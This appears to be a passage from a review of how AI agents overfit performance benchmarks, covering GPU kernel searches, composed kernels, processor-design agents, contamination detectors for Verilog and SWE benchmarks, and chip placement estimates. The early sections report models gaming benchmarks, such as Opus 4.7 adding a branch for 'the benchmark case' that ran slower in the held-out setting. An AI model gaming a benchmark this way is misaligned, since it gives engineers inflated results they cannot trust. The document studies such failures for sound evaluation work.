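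These verdicts involve some judgement. A second language model regraded the 16 failures and five related cases without seeing the original grades, and its grades matched in 15 of the 21 cases. It classified the magnet kernel by Opus 4.7 and another of that model's simulation kernels as harmless noise. Excluding the two failures that both graders considered harmless lowers the failure rate from 30% to 26%, and also excluding the two Opus 4.7 kernels lowers it to 23%. The original auditor comes from the same model family as Opus 4.7, but Gallego has released the code and measurements so others can check the grades.

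### Two kernels in detail

Sumcheck, a step in some cryptographic proofs, verifies the total of a very long sum. Its kernel multiplies the matching entries of several tables of numbers and adds up the products. The number of tables, called the degree, is an input. The benchmark used degree 2 throughout, while the held-out setting used degree 3 and a different prime number for the arithmetic.

In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch for degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its note. The branch handles each pair of entries with three multiplications and no loop. Every other degree goes to a general loop, which the search never timed. The new kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the original on the benchmark but 0.90 times as fast in the held-out setting, degree 3 with the other prime, so an engineer who needed that setting would have done better to keep the original.

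When Gallego later repeated this run, Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel that sped up multiplication only for the benchmark's prime. This kernel had no branch on the degree, so a reviewer who looked only for a branch on degree 2 would have missed the problem. The result was almost the same as before, with a speedup of 5.3 on the benchmark and 0.89 in the held-out setting. Further tests showed that the change of prime caused the gap. The new kernel ran at 3.7 to 11 times the original speed with the benchmark's prime and at 0.85 to 1.17 times with the other.

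The multiplication kernel that slowed to 0.34 is even harder to spot because it has no suspicious branch. Carry-less multiplication works like long multiplication in binary, except that nothing carries from one column to the next. Some encryption schemes depend on it, but Apple's graphics processors have no instruction for it, so a kernel must build it from simpler operations. Opus 4.7 rewrote the routine that multiplies two 64-bit numbers. The new routine prepares a table of 16 multiples of one number, then works through the other number four bits at a time, looking up each result in the table.

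The benchmark multiplies 128-bit numbers, so the compiler puts three copies of this routine into the code that each thread runs. With three copies, the kernel is 2.10 times as fast as the original. The held-out setting multiplies 256-bit numbers, which requires 15 copies. Their working values no longer all fit in the registers, the processor's fastest storage, so some spill into slower memory. The answers remain correct, but the kernel takes about three times as long as the original.

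The 256-bit case does not appear in the model's ten rounds of recorded reasoning. Gallego classes the result as fingerprinting because the compiled program behaves differently in the two settings. The second grader classed it as a method suited to the measured data, which seems more accurate, since nothing in the program detects which setting it is running in. It is an example of the selection on a proxy described earlier.

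The other two models' results on the same tasks suggest that the held-out settings were not simply too hard. The table gives each kernel's speedup on the benchmark, then in the held-out setting.

| Task | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck | 8.14 → 0.90 | 7.27 → 0.93 | 10.1 → 4.28 |
| Carry-less multiplication | 2.10 → 0.34 | 3.44 → 4.13 | 4.25 → 4.49 |
| Cryptographic lookup | 44.0 → 4.80 | 36.5 → wrong answer | 46.0 → 27.2 |

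On each of these three tasks, at least one model produced a large gain that transferred. The kernel with the highest benchmark score was always among those that transferred, so an engineer could have chosen by benchmark score alone. That method would have failed on other tasks. On a task that builds a tree of hashes, GPT-5.5 had the best benchmark speedup, 1.41, but only 0.95 in the held-out setting, whereas Opus 4.7 had 1.21 on the benchmark and 1.10 in the held-out setting. A task that folds a table of numbers gave a similar reversal, with 1.34 and 0.94 for GPT-5.5 against 1.29 and 1.41 for Opus 4.7.

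### Settings that leaked into the instructions

Four of the 37 successful transfers may not be genuine, because those kernels had a branch for one of the three held-out settings that the task descriptions disclosed by mistake. If those four are not counted as successes, 33 of the 53 wins (62%) transferred.

Gallego tested the effect of the leak by rerunning the three tasks with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once with the held-out setting removed from everything the model could see. The scoring was identical in both conditions. Four of the nine final kernels contained a branch for the held-out setting when it was leaked, and none of those four branches appeared when it was removed. This is good evidence that the leak caused them.

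One kernel covered the held-out setting even though GPT-5.5 was not told about that setting. The task computes long chains of hashes, and GPT-5.5 wrote code for a range of hash widths and tuned it for each one. The range included the held-out width of 32 bytes, which is standard in a published signature scheme. In the held-out setting, the kernel was 20.8 times as fast as the original.

It is less clear whether the leak inflated the held-out results. Seven of the nine kernels passed the held-out test with the leak, and eight passed without it. Two of the tasks could hardly have shown a difference, because their held-out settings use the same core computation as the benchmark, so a kernel that speeds up one also speeds up the other. The third task, the Kyber routine, is more informative because its held-out setting changes the arithmetic. The table gives the benchmark speedup followed by the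 held-out speedup.

| Model | Kyber task with the leak | Kyber task without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 2.41 → wrong answer | 2.08 → 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.17 → 0.54 | 2.36 → 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.90 → 2.31 | 2.95 → 0.68 |

GPT-5.5 passed when it could copy the setting from its instructions and failed when it couldn't. The other two models did the opposite. Gallego emphasises the GPT-5.5 result and takes it as causal evidence that the leaked setting had hidden a failure to generalise. But each model was run only once in each condition, so the difference for GPT-5.5 could be chance, as the differences for the other two presumably are.

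### Designing a better held-out test

Gallego draws six rules from these results. One, based on the leaks, is to check the instructions for any mention of the held-out setting before a search begins. A related rule is to choose a setting that the model can't guess. The grid of width 1,536 exposed GPT-5.5's magnet kernel because 1,536 is not a power of two, and a held-out width of 192 did the same for its fluid simulation. A width of 512 would have been a more natural choice for a test, but easier for a model to anticipate.

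The held-out test should measure speed as well as correctness. Eight of the nine kernels with neglected code gave correct answers in the held-out setting but ran more slowly than the original, so they would have passed a test of correctness alone. Engineers could miss such slowdowns in practice because they commonly run many correctness tests over varied inputs but time a program on only a few.

Gallego recommends searching the code for branches on the measured values as an easy first filter. This would have caught every kernel that gamed the benchmark through an explicit branch, but not the carry-less multiplication kernel or the constant that was off by 5. It can also flag legitimate code, such as a kernel that tunes all its branches equally well. His remaining rules are to avoid relying on instructions that forbid gaming, which the sumcheck kernel literally satisfied, and to publish the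 cause of each failure together with the overall rate.

The rate is tentative because the study is a preprint by a single author, who used one type of chip, the Apple M1 Pro, and mostly ran each combination of task and model once. When he repeated three of Opus 4.7's runs, the sumcheck failure recurred and a hash-chain kernel succeeded again, but the carry-less multiplication run produced no win because all ten new kernels were slower than the original. He concludes that the gap between benchmark and held-out speed comes from the task and the selection pressure rather than from one lucky run, which the sumcheck result supports but the carry-less multiplication result does not.

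The failure rate also depends on the choice of held-out settings. Gallego picked many of them to break particular shortcuts, and several change two or three things at once. An engineer whose next problem differs only slightly from the benchmark would probably see a failure rate below 30%, and one with more varied work might see a higher rate. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the scores from the models' ordinary habits. That would take a comparison group in which the models write kernels for the same tasks without seeing any scores. The individual runs do provide some evidence. In the three that Gallego plots, benchmark and held-out speed rise together until a specialised piece of code enters the winning kernel, and then diverge.

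### Kernels that fail in combination

Installing a kernel alongside other new kernels can also expose it to unfamiliar conditions, even when the size and data stay the same. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by breaking 47 AI models down into tasks at four levels, each built from the one before: basic operations, larger operations, large modules such as a complete neural network layer, and whole models. Each module calls the smaller kernels beneath it, as it would in production software.

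Five agents optimised 132 of these tasks over 6,900 agent-hours. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents, KDA and AKO add a specialised procedure for writing kernels to such agents, and Dr. Kernel is a model trained to write kernels. The agents had to beat a demanding baseline of kernels that specialists had written for production software such as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

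The researchers first tested each large module with the production versions of its smaller kernels, and 71 modules were correct and at least as fast as the production version. They then also used the same agent's smaller kernels, all of which had passed their individual tests. Of the 71 modules, 26 (37%) failed the correctness test, including 13 of Codex's 18. Some of the modules that still passed became much slower. The most extreme case was a part of the object detector YOLOv10, which fell from 30.3 times the production speed to 7.2 times.

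These failures show that kernels that succeed separately can fail together, but overfitting need not be the cause in every case. For example, small rounding errors that are acceptable in one kernel may add up across several, even if no agent fitted its code to the test. The case for overfitting is stronger where a kernel relies on a condition that held only in the isolated test.

Oliaro and colleagues addressed this by having the agents finish the smaller kernels first, then rewrite the larger modules with those kernels in place. This produced 80 correct modules that were at least as fast as production, up from the 45 that remained after the earlier combination. Part of the improvement may come from a second attempt at each module, since 80 is more than the original 71. But the result makes sense, because the new search scored each module under the conditions in which it would run.

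Whole models were a harder test. The researchers installed the winning kernels in 11 models, using two sets of kernels from each agent, for a total of 110 installations. Only 22 ran correctly without changes. Of the kernel failures the researchers could explain, 86% were either conflicts with the software that compiles the model or crashes on input shapes absent from the isolated tests. Some kernels, for instance, had a fixed batch size, although batch size varies in real use.

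After the researchers removed the faulty kernels, the models ran at 0.96 to 1.25 times their production speed on average, depending on the agent and the set of kernels. Four of the agents had achieved average speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 on the separate tasks. Overfitting does not explain the whole difference. If a module accounts for a tenth of a model's running time, making it six times as fast speeds up the model by only 9%, even when the gain transfers perfectly. Gains were largest in models where the rewritten kernels took up most of the running time, such as YOLOv10, which ran up to 2.2 times as fast.

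The separate scores also ranked the agents misleadingly. Claude Code matched or beat KDA at every level, and its large modules averaged 4.74 times production speed, compared with 3.05 for KDA. But after faulty kernels were removed, KDA's sets worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's in only 6. Speedups in the working models were nearly equal, at 1.13 for KDA and 1.09 for Claude Code. Both agents use the same Claude model, but KDA adds a planning and review procedure. Oliaro and colleagues point out that a benchmark of isolated kernels does not reward such a procedure.

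### Processor components and unseen programs

A team can't run part of a processor before it is manufactured, so an automatic search for better designs has to rely on a simulator. The simulator replays *traces*, which are recordings of the instructions that real programs executed, and estimates how many instructions the processor would complete per clock cycle. Traces are the test inputs, as matrix sizes are for a kernel, so it matters which workloads the search used and whether anyone tested the result on different ones.

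Verkor, a chip design start-up, gave its AI agent, Design Conductor, a short written brief for a small processor called VerCore. The agent had to produce the complete design, from the RTL to the physical layout. The overall goal was to maximise the processor's score on CoreMark, a small benchmark for embedded processors and the only program named in the brief for measuring speed. The brief also required a simple five-stage pipeline that starts one instruction at a time, limited the average to 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and suggested a clock rate of 1.6 GHz. Verkor told the agent to check correctness by comparing the design with Spike, a reference simulator of the instruction set.

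Verkor found that without the limit on clock cycles, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at handling branches and at forwarding, which means passing a result directly to the next instruction that needs it. When given the limit, the agent added a cycle counter to its own tests and checked that the processor met it. A general instruction to maximise a score was evidently not enough to make the agent measure everything that affects speed.

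CoreMark consists of a few short routines, so a high score does not show how well VerCore would run other programs. The lack of tests on other programs is not evidence of overfitting. The prescribed structure also gives the agent less room to fit the benchmark than, say, a branch predictor with thousands of adjustable entries would.

*ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 20 design problems covering processor cores, memory, AI accelerators and communication between chips. With full support, an agent could submit a design, receive a score from the official simulator and try again. Each problem has a fixed workload, which is used both to guide the search and to calculate the final score. Three of the agents reached a geometric mean of 1.68 to 1.75 times the baseline performance, and the fourth matched the baseline.

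Because the same workload does both jobs, these scores can't show whether a design would help with a different one. How much that matters depends on the problem. In one problem, eight accelerators connected in a ring must combine their data, and GPT-5.5 reduced the time from 15,775 to 10,188 cycles. It first tried an algorithm with fewer steps, but this was slow because it sent data across long distances around the ring. It then went back to the direct method, split the data into eight pieces and kept four in progress at once. This specialisation is legitimate if an engineer is building exactly that ring for exactly that operation. A cache replacement policy decides what to discard when a processor's small, fast memory of recently used data is full. It has to work for whatever programs the processor's owners run, so a score on one fixed set of traces supports a weaker conclusion.

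*ArchEval* also posed each problem without access to a simulator. The agent received a description of the task and evidence about the workload, and had to submit a design based on its own analysis. GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.74 to 1.21, and the other three agents dropped below the baseline, to between 0.45 and 0.72. The drop measures how much the agents depended on simulator feedback. It doesn't show a failure to transfer, because the agents produced new designs for the same workload and nobody moved a finished design to a new setting.

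The agents had good reason to depend on the simulator. GPT-5.5 wrote a working program to predict performance for 18 of the 20 problems, but the programs' rankings of its candidate designs agreed only weakly with the simulator's (the median agreement was 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). An agent that judges designs this poorly on its own would struggle to reject one that merely suits the simulator's workload. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards stop agents from altering the simulator or reading hidden answers, but not from overfitting the feedback they see. Without a simulator, some agents had the opposite problem and barely responded to the workload. Three of the four agents chose the same ring algorithm for all five versions of a communication task that differed only in the pattern of data exchange.

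In *Agentic Architect*, Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues (2026) kept some workloads out of the search. They used Claude Opus 5 to improve three kinds of processor component: cache replacement policies, prefetchers (which load data before a program asks for them) and branch predictors (which guess the path a program will take). Each search tried 100 candidates. The software rejected any design that needed over 30% more area or power than the starting design, since a search could otherwise produce faster designs just by adding memory.

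The searches used subsets of 58 and 64 traces, chosen to cover a wide range of behaviour, from four collections of programs. They used none from a fifth collection, published by Google. The final evaluation used 213 traces for caches and prefetchers, including 45 from Google, and 191 for branch predictors. On a single core, the best evolved cache policy was 1.4% faster than Mockingjay, a strong published design, and the best first-level cache prefetcher was 4.9% faster than its strongest published competitor.

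These averages include the traces that guided the search, which could hide overfitting. The cache search used 58 of the 213 traces, or 27%. A gain of about 5.2% on those traces and none on the others would also produce an overall average of 1.4%. The separate results for unseen traces therefore matter more than the averages, and Kypriotis and colleagues report that the evolved designs kept their advantages there. They attribute the best cache policy's lead over Mockingjay partly to its performance on unseen traces, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

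The four collections used in the search contribute 168 traces from only 45 programs, so an unseen trace from them may record another part of a program that the search had already used. The Google traces provide a stronger test because they come from entirely different programs. The search simulated one core for 200 million instructions per trace, whereas the final tests ran for a billion instructions on one core and also included four-core processors. With four cores, the cache policy's lead over Mockingjay was 1.7%, slightly more than with one.

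The search for a branch predictor instead aimed to maximise instructions per cycle per watt. The resulting predictor takes up 10.58% of the area of TAGE-SC-L, the leading design from which the search began, and keeps 97.62% of its speed. It uses 4.62% less power in the researchers' model. Dividing the remaining speed by the remaining power shows that the search gave up 2.4% of the speed for a gain of about 2.3% on its objective. Whether that is an improvement depends on the processor the team wants to build, which tests on unseen traces can't settle. Such tests also can't reveal errors in the simulator or power model, because the search and the final evaluation used the same simulator and power model.

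## Tests for memorised answers in Verilog and software benchmarks

A memorised solution can work well in every setting, so researchers have to test the model itself for memorisation. Some measure how confidently it predicts the benchmark's text, or how often it repeats the same answer. Others reword the tasks to see whether its score falls, or give it tasks written after its training ended. Most of the Verilog results below come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are useful mainly as evidence about the methods.

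### Confidence and repetition

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Training on a text tends to raise these probabilities. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, used this to build a test called Min-K% Prob. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that the model finds very unlikely, while a familiar text contains fewer. The test has four steps:

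1. Run the text through the model and record the probability of each token.
2. Keep the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best.
3. Take the logarithm of each of these probabilities and average the results.
4. Classify the text as seen in training if the average is above a chosen threshold.

In an invented example, a line of Verilog has ten tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.02, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.10, 0.99 and 0.60. With k = 20, the test uses only the lowest two, 0.02 and 0.10. Their natural logarithms are −3.91 and −2.30, which average −3.11. A second model gives those two tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.50 and the other eight the same probabilities as the first model, so its average is −0.80. With a threshold of −2, the test classifies only the second model as having seen the line, though that model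 might just be better at predicting Verilog.

Shi and colleagues instead reported the AUC, which does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text outside it, so random guessing gives 0.5. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 on Wikipedia articles and did better with longer texts and larger models.

Many companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities. *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test called CDD (contamination detection via output distribution), which needs only the model's answers. The tester first asks for one answer with randomness switched off, so that the model always picks its most probable token, and then for 50 answers with randomness switched on. An answer counts as a near-copy if it differs from the first by at most 5% of the length in tokens.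 If more than 1% of the 50 are near-copies, the test flags the task as contaminated.

One near-copy among 50 answers is 2%, which is enough to meet the threshold. This is a low bar for Verilog, because benchmarks often ask for small standard circuits such as a shift register or an 8-bit adder. There are only a few natural ways to write these, so a model that writes them well will often produce nearly the same code twice.

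### Contamination rates in VerilogEval and RTLLM

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *VeriContaminated*, applied both tests to 12 general and code-writing models. They used two public benchmarks of Verilog tasks described in English, VerilogEval (156 tasks) and RTLLM (50 tasks). For eight of these models, the table shows the share of tasks that each test flagged and the share that the model solved.

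| Model | RTLLM: CDD | RTLLM: Min-K% | RTLLM: solved | VerilogEval: CDD | VerilogEval: Min-K% | VerilogEval: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98% | 44% | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 32% | 99% | 97% | 37% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 22% | 84% | 20% | 33% | 53% | 10% |
| LLaMA 2 | 24% | 84% | 0% | 18% | 68% | 4% |
| CodeQwen 1.5 | 78% | 10% | 26% | 26% | 4% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 58% | 8% | 42% | 27% | 10% | 20% |
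| Minitron 4B | 38% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-2 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Wang, Shao and colleagues conclude that nearly 100% contamination explains why the two GPT models beat the others. The last column for each benchmark makes this doubtful. If GPT-4o had memorised the answers to all the RTLLM tasks, it should have solved far more than 44% of them. Min-K% Prob flagged 84% of the same tasks for LLaMA 2, which solved none. The flags could still be correct, because a model can see an answer in training and fail to reproduce it, but such exposure wouldn't raise its score.

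The team's use of Min-K% Prob adds to the doubt, because they appear to have applied it to answers that the models generated. Shi and colleagues designed it for a fixed text, such as the benchmark's reference solution. A model usually gives high probabilities to its own output, so the test would measure confidence more than memory. The rates also depend heavily on the settings. When the team relaxed CDD's limit for near-copies from 5% to over 90% of the length, it flagged more than 90% of tasks on both benchmarks.

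The team also compared the benchmarks with training data, which is a more direct test. RTLCoder and Verigen are collections of Verilog code that researchers use to train models. For each benchmark solution, the team looked for the design in each collection with the most similar syntax tree, a representation of code structure, and found many close matches. These matches are good evidence of overlap, although two people who independently write a standard adder may also produce similar trees. The method works only when the developer publishes the training data.

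The team then trained LLaMA 3.1 8B on each collection. They show two tasks in which the trained model produced code close to the reference solution while the original model failed. In one of them, a shift register, the original model moved the bits in the wrong direction. The improvement could come from training on a benchmark answer or from learning how shift registers work from other examples.

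CDD rates also rose with model size. Even when the researchers counted only exact copies, CDD flagged nearly every task for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 3.1, compared with about 20% for the 8-billion version. They attribute this to the larger models having covered more training data. Greater skill would produce the same pattern, because a more skilled model is more likely to give the same answer each time.

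### The cost of removing suspicious answers

Dong and colleagues also proposed TED, a correction for contaminated scores. It discards answers that nearly match the model's most probable answer, removes duplicates from the rest, and calculates the pass rate from what remains. In their tests, TED removed up to 66.9% of the score increase that contamination had caused.

The correction can also remove correct answers that the model didn't memorise. Suppose a model answers a counter task 50 times. Thirty answers are identical and correct. The other 20 all differ, and 10 of them are correct. The pass rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. TED deletes the 30 identical answers and reports 10 out of 20, or 50%. The drop is the same whether the model memorised that counter or can write any counter, so its size doesn't measure contamination.

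Wang, Shao and colleagues tested TED on their two trained versions of LLaMA 3.1, removing a growing percentage of the most suspicious answers. Pass rates fell as they removed more, and the share of answers with valid syntax fell about twice as fast as the share that worked. On RTLLM, the score with 15 attempts per task stayed high until they removed about 40% of the answers. Accuracy on VerilogEval fell more steeply. The team considers the overall drop in performance limited, but acknowledges that the method can reduce accuracy and calls for versions designed for hardware.

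### Why the detectors disagree

CDD flagged 78% of the RTLLM tasks for CodeQwen, while Min-K% Prob flagged 10%. For LLaMA 2, CDD flagged 24% and Min-K% Prob flagged 84%. The two tests can disagree because CDD measures repetition and Min-K% Prob measures confidence, and training on an answer can produce one without the other.

In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) trained small models on problems from three mathematics and coding benchmarks, then tested how well both methods could distinguish those problems from ones he hadn't used. He tested the largest model, with 410 million parameters, in 27 combinations of benchmark, training method and number of repetitions. CDD was more than 55% accurate in only 7 of these, compared with 25 for Min-K% Prob and 26 for perplexity, a simpler measure based on the probabilities of all the tokens. When each problem had appeared only once in the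 added training data, CDD was 50% to 53% accurate, where guessing would be 50% accurate. The models had learned from the problems without memorising them word for word, so they still gave varied answers.

Dong and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. In their coding tests, CDD was right in 71.5% of cases and Min-K% Prob in 56.3%. They used larger models, which memorise more easily. They also used fixed thresholds, whereas Sela chose the best threshold for each method after seeing the results. An engineer who tests a commercial model has no known cases to use for choosing a threshold. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) calls the choice of threshold an overlooked challenge.

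The encouraging early results for Min-K% Prob may partly reflect a flaw in the test data. The Wikipedia articles that Shi and colleagues treated as seen dated from before 2017, and the unseen ones described events from 2023 onwards, so a method could separate the two groups by detecting newer topics and vocabulary. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) removed this difference by drawing seen and unseen texts from the same collection. Five methods, including Min-K% Prob, then had AUCs below 0.6 for almost every type of text. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) examined six datasets used to validate such methods. A simple classifier using only the words in each text and no language model found strong differences between the seen and unseen groups in all six.

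Code raises a further difficulty because programmers reuse so much of it. Duan and colleagues found that 76.9% of the seven-word sequences in unseen GitHub files also appeared somewhere in the training data, compared with 32.5% for Wikipedia. A benchmark module that a model has never seen may therefore consist almost entirely of fragments that were in its training data. Despite this overlap, the methods did somewhat better on GitHub files than on other text, with AUCs of up to about 0.7. However, when the researchers changed a few tokens in a text that the model had seen, the methods classified it as unseen with high confidence.

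*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that membership inference can work on language models when the tester pools many documents, although it is unreliable on single ones. Methods that compare the model with other models trained for the purpose need more computation and can also beat chance, but *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes their overall success as limited. The rates in *VeriContaminated* count separate verdicts on single tasks, where membership inference is weakest.

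Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, compared five contamination detectors on eight benchmarks and found little agreement between them. They also trained a model on benchmark questions with the answers rewritten as step-by-step reasoning, and all five detectors had difficulty detecting this contamination.

### Rewritten circuit descriptions

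Rewording a task can test for memorisation without access to the model's probabilities or training data. If a model's success depends on recognising the original wording, a new description of the same circuit should lower its score. In *RTL-BenchMT*, a paper for the 2026 Design Automation Conference, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to produce four new versions of each description. One agent rewrote the description in a different style, such as a tutorial or a formal specification, and another checked that the meaning hadn't changed.

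CodeV, a model trained specifically to write Verilog, scored 9.6% lower on the new versions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored slightly lower, and LLaMA scored up to 6.1% higher. Wang, Liu and colleagues interpret CodeV's drop as a sign of overfitting. They consider a model overfitted to a task if it passes with the original description but fails with a rewritten one.

Models with no overfitting at all would often meet this condition. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving any version of any task, and each attempt is independent. On 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of tasks, it will pass the original and fail a given rewrite. On another 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, it will fail the original and pass the rewrite. Its expected score is the same on both versions, although the rule would count a fifth of the benchmark as overfitted. (Real tasks vary in difficulty, and a model with the same average score would then change its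 result less often, because it nearly always passes the easy tasks and fails the hard ones.)

The rule is even less reliable if failing one of the four rewrites is enough. The same model would pass the original and fail at least one rewrite on 0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁴) = 53% of tasks, but would fail the original and pass at least one rewrite on only 0.3 × (1 − 0.3⁴) = 30%. It would appear to lose more tasks than it gains purely because it had four chances to fail, so a fair comparison takes one rewrite at a time.

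For a single rewrite, the drop in the number of tasks solved equals the number lost minus the number gained. The losses alone are therefore weak evidence of overfitting, but the losses and gains together indicate whether the drop could be luck. On a benchmark of 156 tasks, a drop of 9.6 percentage points is a net loss of 15. If a model lost 20 tasks and gained 5, chance would produce a gap at least that large in either direction only about 0.4% of the time. If it lost 45 and gained 30, the net loss would be the same, but the probability would be about 11%.

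Wang, Liu and colleagues plotted both gains and losses. CodeV had the most losses and LLaMA had the most gains, which they interpret as a sign that LLaMA generalises well. Some of those gains could equally come from luck or from clearer descriptions in the rewritten tasks. They also found flaws, mostly ambiguous descriptions, in 4% to 10% of the tasks in each benchmark they checked, and a rewrite might accidentally resolve an ambiguity or introduce one.

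Every model received the same rewritten descriptions, but CodeV's score fell while GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's changed little and LLaMA's rose. Harder descriptions are therefore unlikely to explain CodeV's whole loss. CodeV may have memorised answers, or its special training may have suited it to one style of description. New tasks in the original style would help separate these explanations, because CodeV would do badly on them if it had memorised answers but keep its score if it depended on the style.

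### New circuits from Tiny Tapeout

Tiny Tapeout is an educational programme that manufactures many people's small circuits together on one chip. Each year it runs two to five production rounds, called shuttles, and participants publish their designs on GitHub. In *NotSoTiny*, Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) turned these designs into a benchmark that they can renew automatically. Their software removes one module from a design, and the model must write it using the rest of the design as a guide. The researchers plan to add designs from new shuttles and drop those from old ones when necessary.

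People often resubmit a circuit to a later shuttle with small changes, so a recent task may not be new. When the software found near-copies, it kept only the one from the oldest shuttle, which reduced 5,309 tasks to 3,062. It then discarded tasks whose reference solution failed an automatic check against itself, which left 1,114.

Ghorab and colleagues judged answers by formal equivalence checking because the participants' own testbenches were too weak. Half of those testbenches contained at most one check on the circuit's behaviour, and between 95% and 97% of the answers with valid syntax passed them. Under equivalence checking, the best of 11 models, Qwen3-Coder, solved 23.4% of the tasks, although 86.8% of its answers had valid syntax. Three other large models from 2025, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, solved between 19% and 21%.

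These scores are well below those on older Verilog benchmarks, but the gap doesn't show that models had memorised the older tasks, because NotSoTiny's missing modules are longer and depend on the rest of the design, and its scoring is stricter. Comparing scores between shuttles is a better test, because the task type and scoring stay the same. If models had memorised older designs, they should do best on the oldest shuttle. The four models named above averaged 13% on the oldest, 26% on one from the middle and 19% on the newest. That doesn't suggest memorisation, though differences in difficulty between shuttles could hide a modest effect.

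Ghorab and colleagues also used Min-K% Prob to compare NotSoTiny with RTLLM. Because no reliable threshold exists, they compared average values for 11 models released in the second half of 2024. They measured the reference solutions without a prompt, which avoids the effect of detailed instructions that Wang, Shao and colleagues had noticed. RTLLM had consistently higher values, so Ghorab and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to have seen its solutions than NotSoTiny's.

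The result has other possible explanations. RTLLM's modules are simpler and more standard, so a model could predict them more easily even if it had never seen them. NotSoTiny's modules also use signal names established in other parts of the design, which the test left out. Without that context, even a model that predicts Verilog well would predict the modules less accurately.

### New issues and disguised repositories

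Software benchmarks can renew their tasks more often because programmers report bugs every day. LiveCodeBench, an early example, collects programming puzzles as contests release them. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) and *SWE-rebench* (2025) extend the idea to bugs in real GitHub projects. *SWE-rebench* marks a result as possibly contaminated if the issue is older than the model's release. Its developers run every model five times themselves, using the same agent software and prompts so that differences in these don't affect the ranking.

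Using recent tasks reduces the risk of contamination only until developers train the next models on newer data. It also doesn't stop an agent with internet access from looking up the published fix during the test. Writing new tasks by hand is slower but can keep the answers out of the project's public history. DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark described in *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), contains 113 handwritten tasks from 91 projects, and its developers did not add the reference solutions to those projects.

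A model may score lower on new issues than on old ones because it memorised the old ones or because the new ones are harder, as in the ImageNet replication. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, separated these explanations by disguising the code and testing the effect on old and new tasks. The old tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, whose problems OpenAI had already found in models' training. The new tasks came from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench and were more recent than all four models in the study: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

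The researchers first checked for recall by giving each model the identifier of a SWE-bench task and a small part of the issue description, with no access to the code. They then revealed more of the description in stages, and after each stage human experts looked for correct details that the model hadn't yet received. With every model, they found such details for more than 65% of the tasks. This figure includes the names of files and functions, which someone who knows a popular project could sometimes guess. For more than 18% of the tasks, the models produced details of the fix or its tests, which is stronger evidence of memorisation.

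The disguise changed four things:

- a language model reworded the issue description
- software replaced the project's own file, class and function names, so that `QuerySet`, for example, became `LedgerSuite`
- functions and classes appeared in a different order within each file
- an agent rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did

For the last two changes, the researchers ran the project's tests to confirm that existing features still worked and the bug remained. The software translated the new names back before running anything, so the agents faced the same bugs in code that looked unfamiliar.

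On SWE-bench Verified, the full disguise lowered the four models' pass rates by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Changing the names had the largest effect of any single step. The agents also took more actions, over 80% of which went into exploring the project and finding the relevant code. On the new tasks, the disguise again made the agents do more work, but their pass rates held steady.

The new tasks make this result convincing. Names like `LedgerSuite` could confuse an agent that had never seen the original project, and that confusion could lower pass rates on SWE-bench. But it should then have lowered them on the new tasks too. The main weakness is the size of the comparison. Chen and colleagues describe continually renewed benchmarks in general as limited in scale, and a small set of tasks could miss a modest drop.

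The result also doesn't prove that the models had memorised the fixes. SWE-bench draws on a few very popular projects, and models may have learned their layout from documentation and everyday use as well as from the benchmark's answers. That familiarity helps an engineer who works on one of those projects, but it would not help with a company's private code, so a SWE-bench Verified score would overstate what these models can do there.

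## Chip placement scores compared with finished layouts

A placement program can score well and still produce a slow chip, even if it has memorised nothing. Its score usually comes from an early estimate, made before anyone knows how long the wires will be or how late the signals will arrive. Researchers can check the estimate by taking the same placements through the remaining design steps and measuring the finished layouts.

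### Why placement programs use estimates

Placement sets the positions of *macros*, which are large blocks such as memories, and *standard cells*, which are small logic gates. A circuit may have dozens or hundreds of macros and millions of standard cells. Engineers usually place the macros first, which limits where the cells and wires can go.

After placement, the software builds the network that carries the clock signal. Global routing then chooses an approximate path for each wire, and detailed routing fixes the exact path. In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) ran placements of ten circuits through all these steps. This took an average of 3.7 hours per placement, whereas estimating wire length takes less than a minute. At 3.7 hours each, comparing 10,000 placements one after another would take more than four years.

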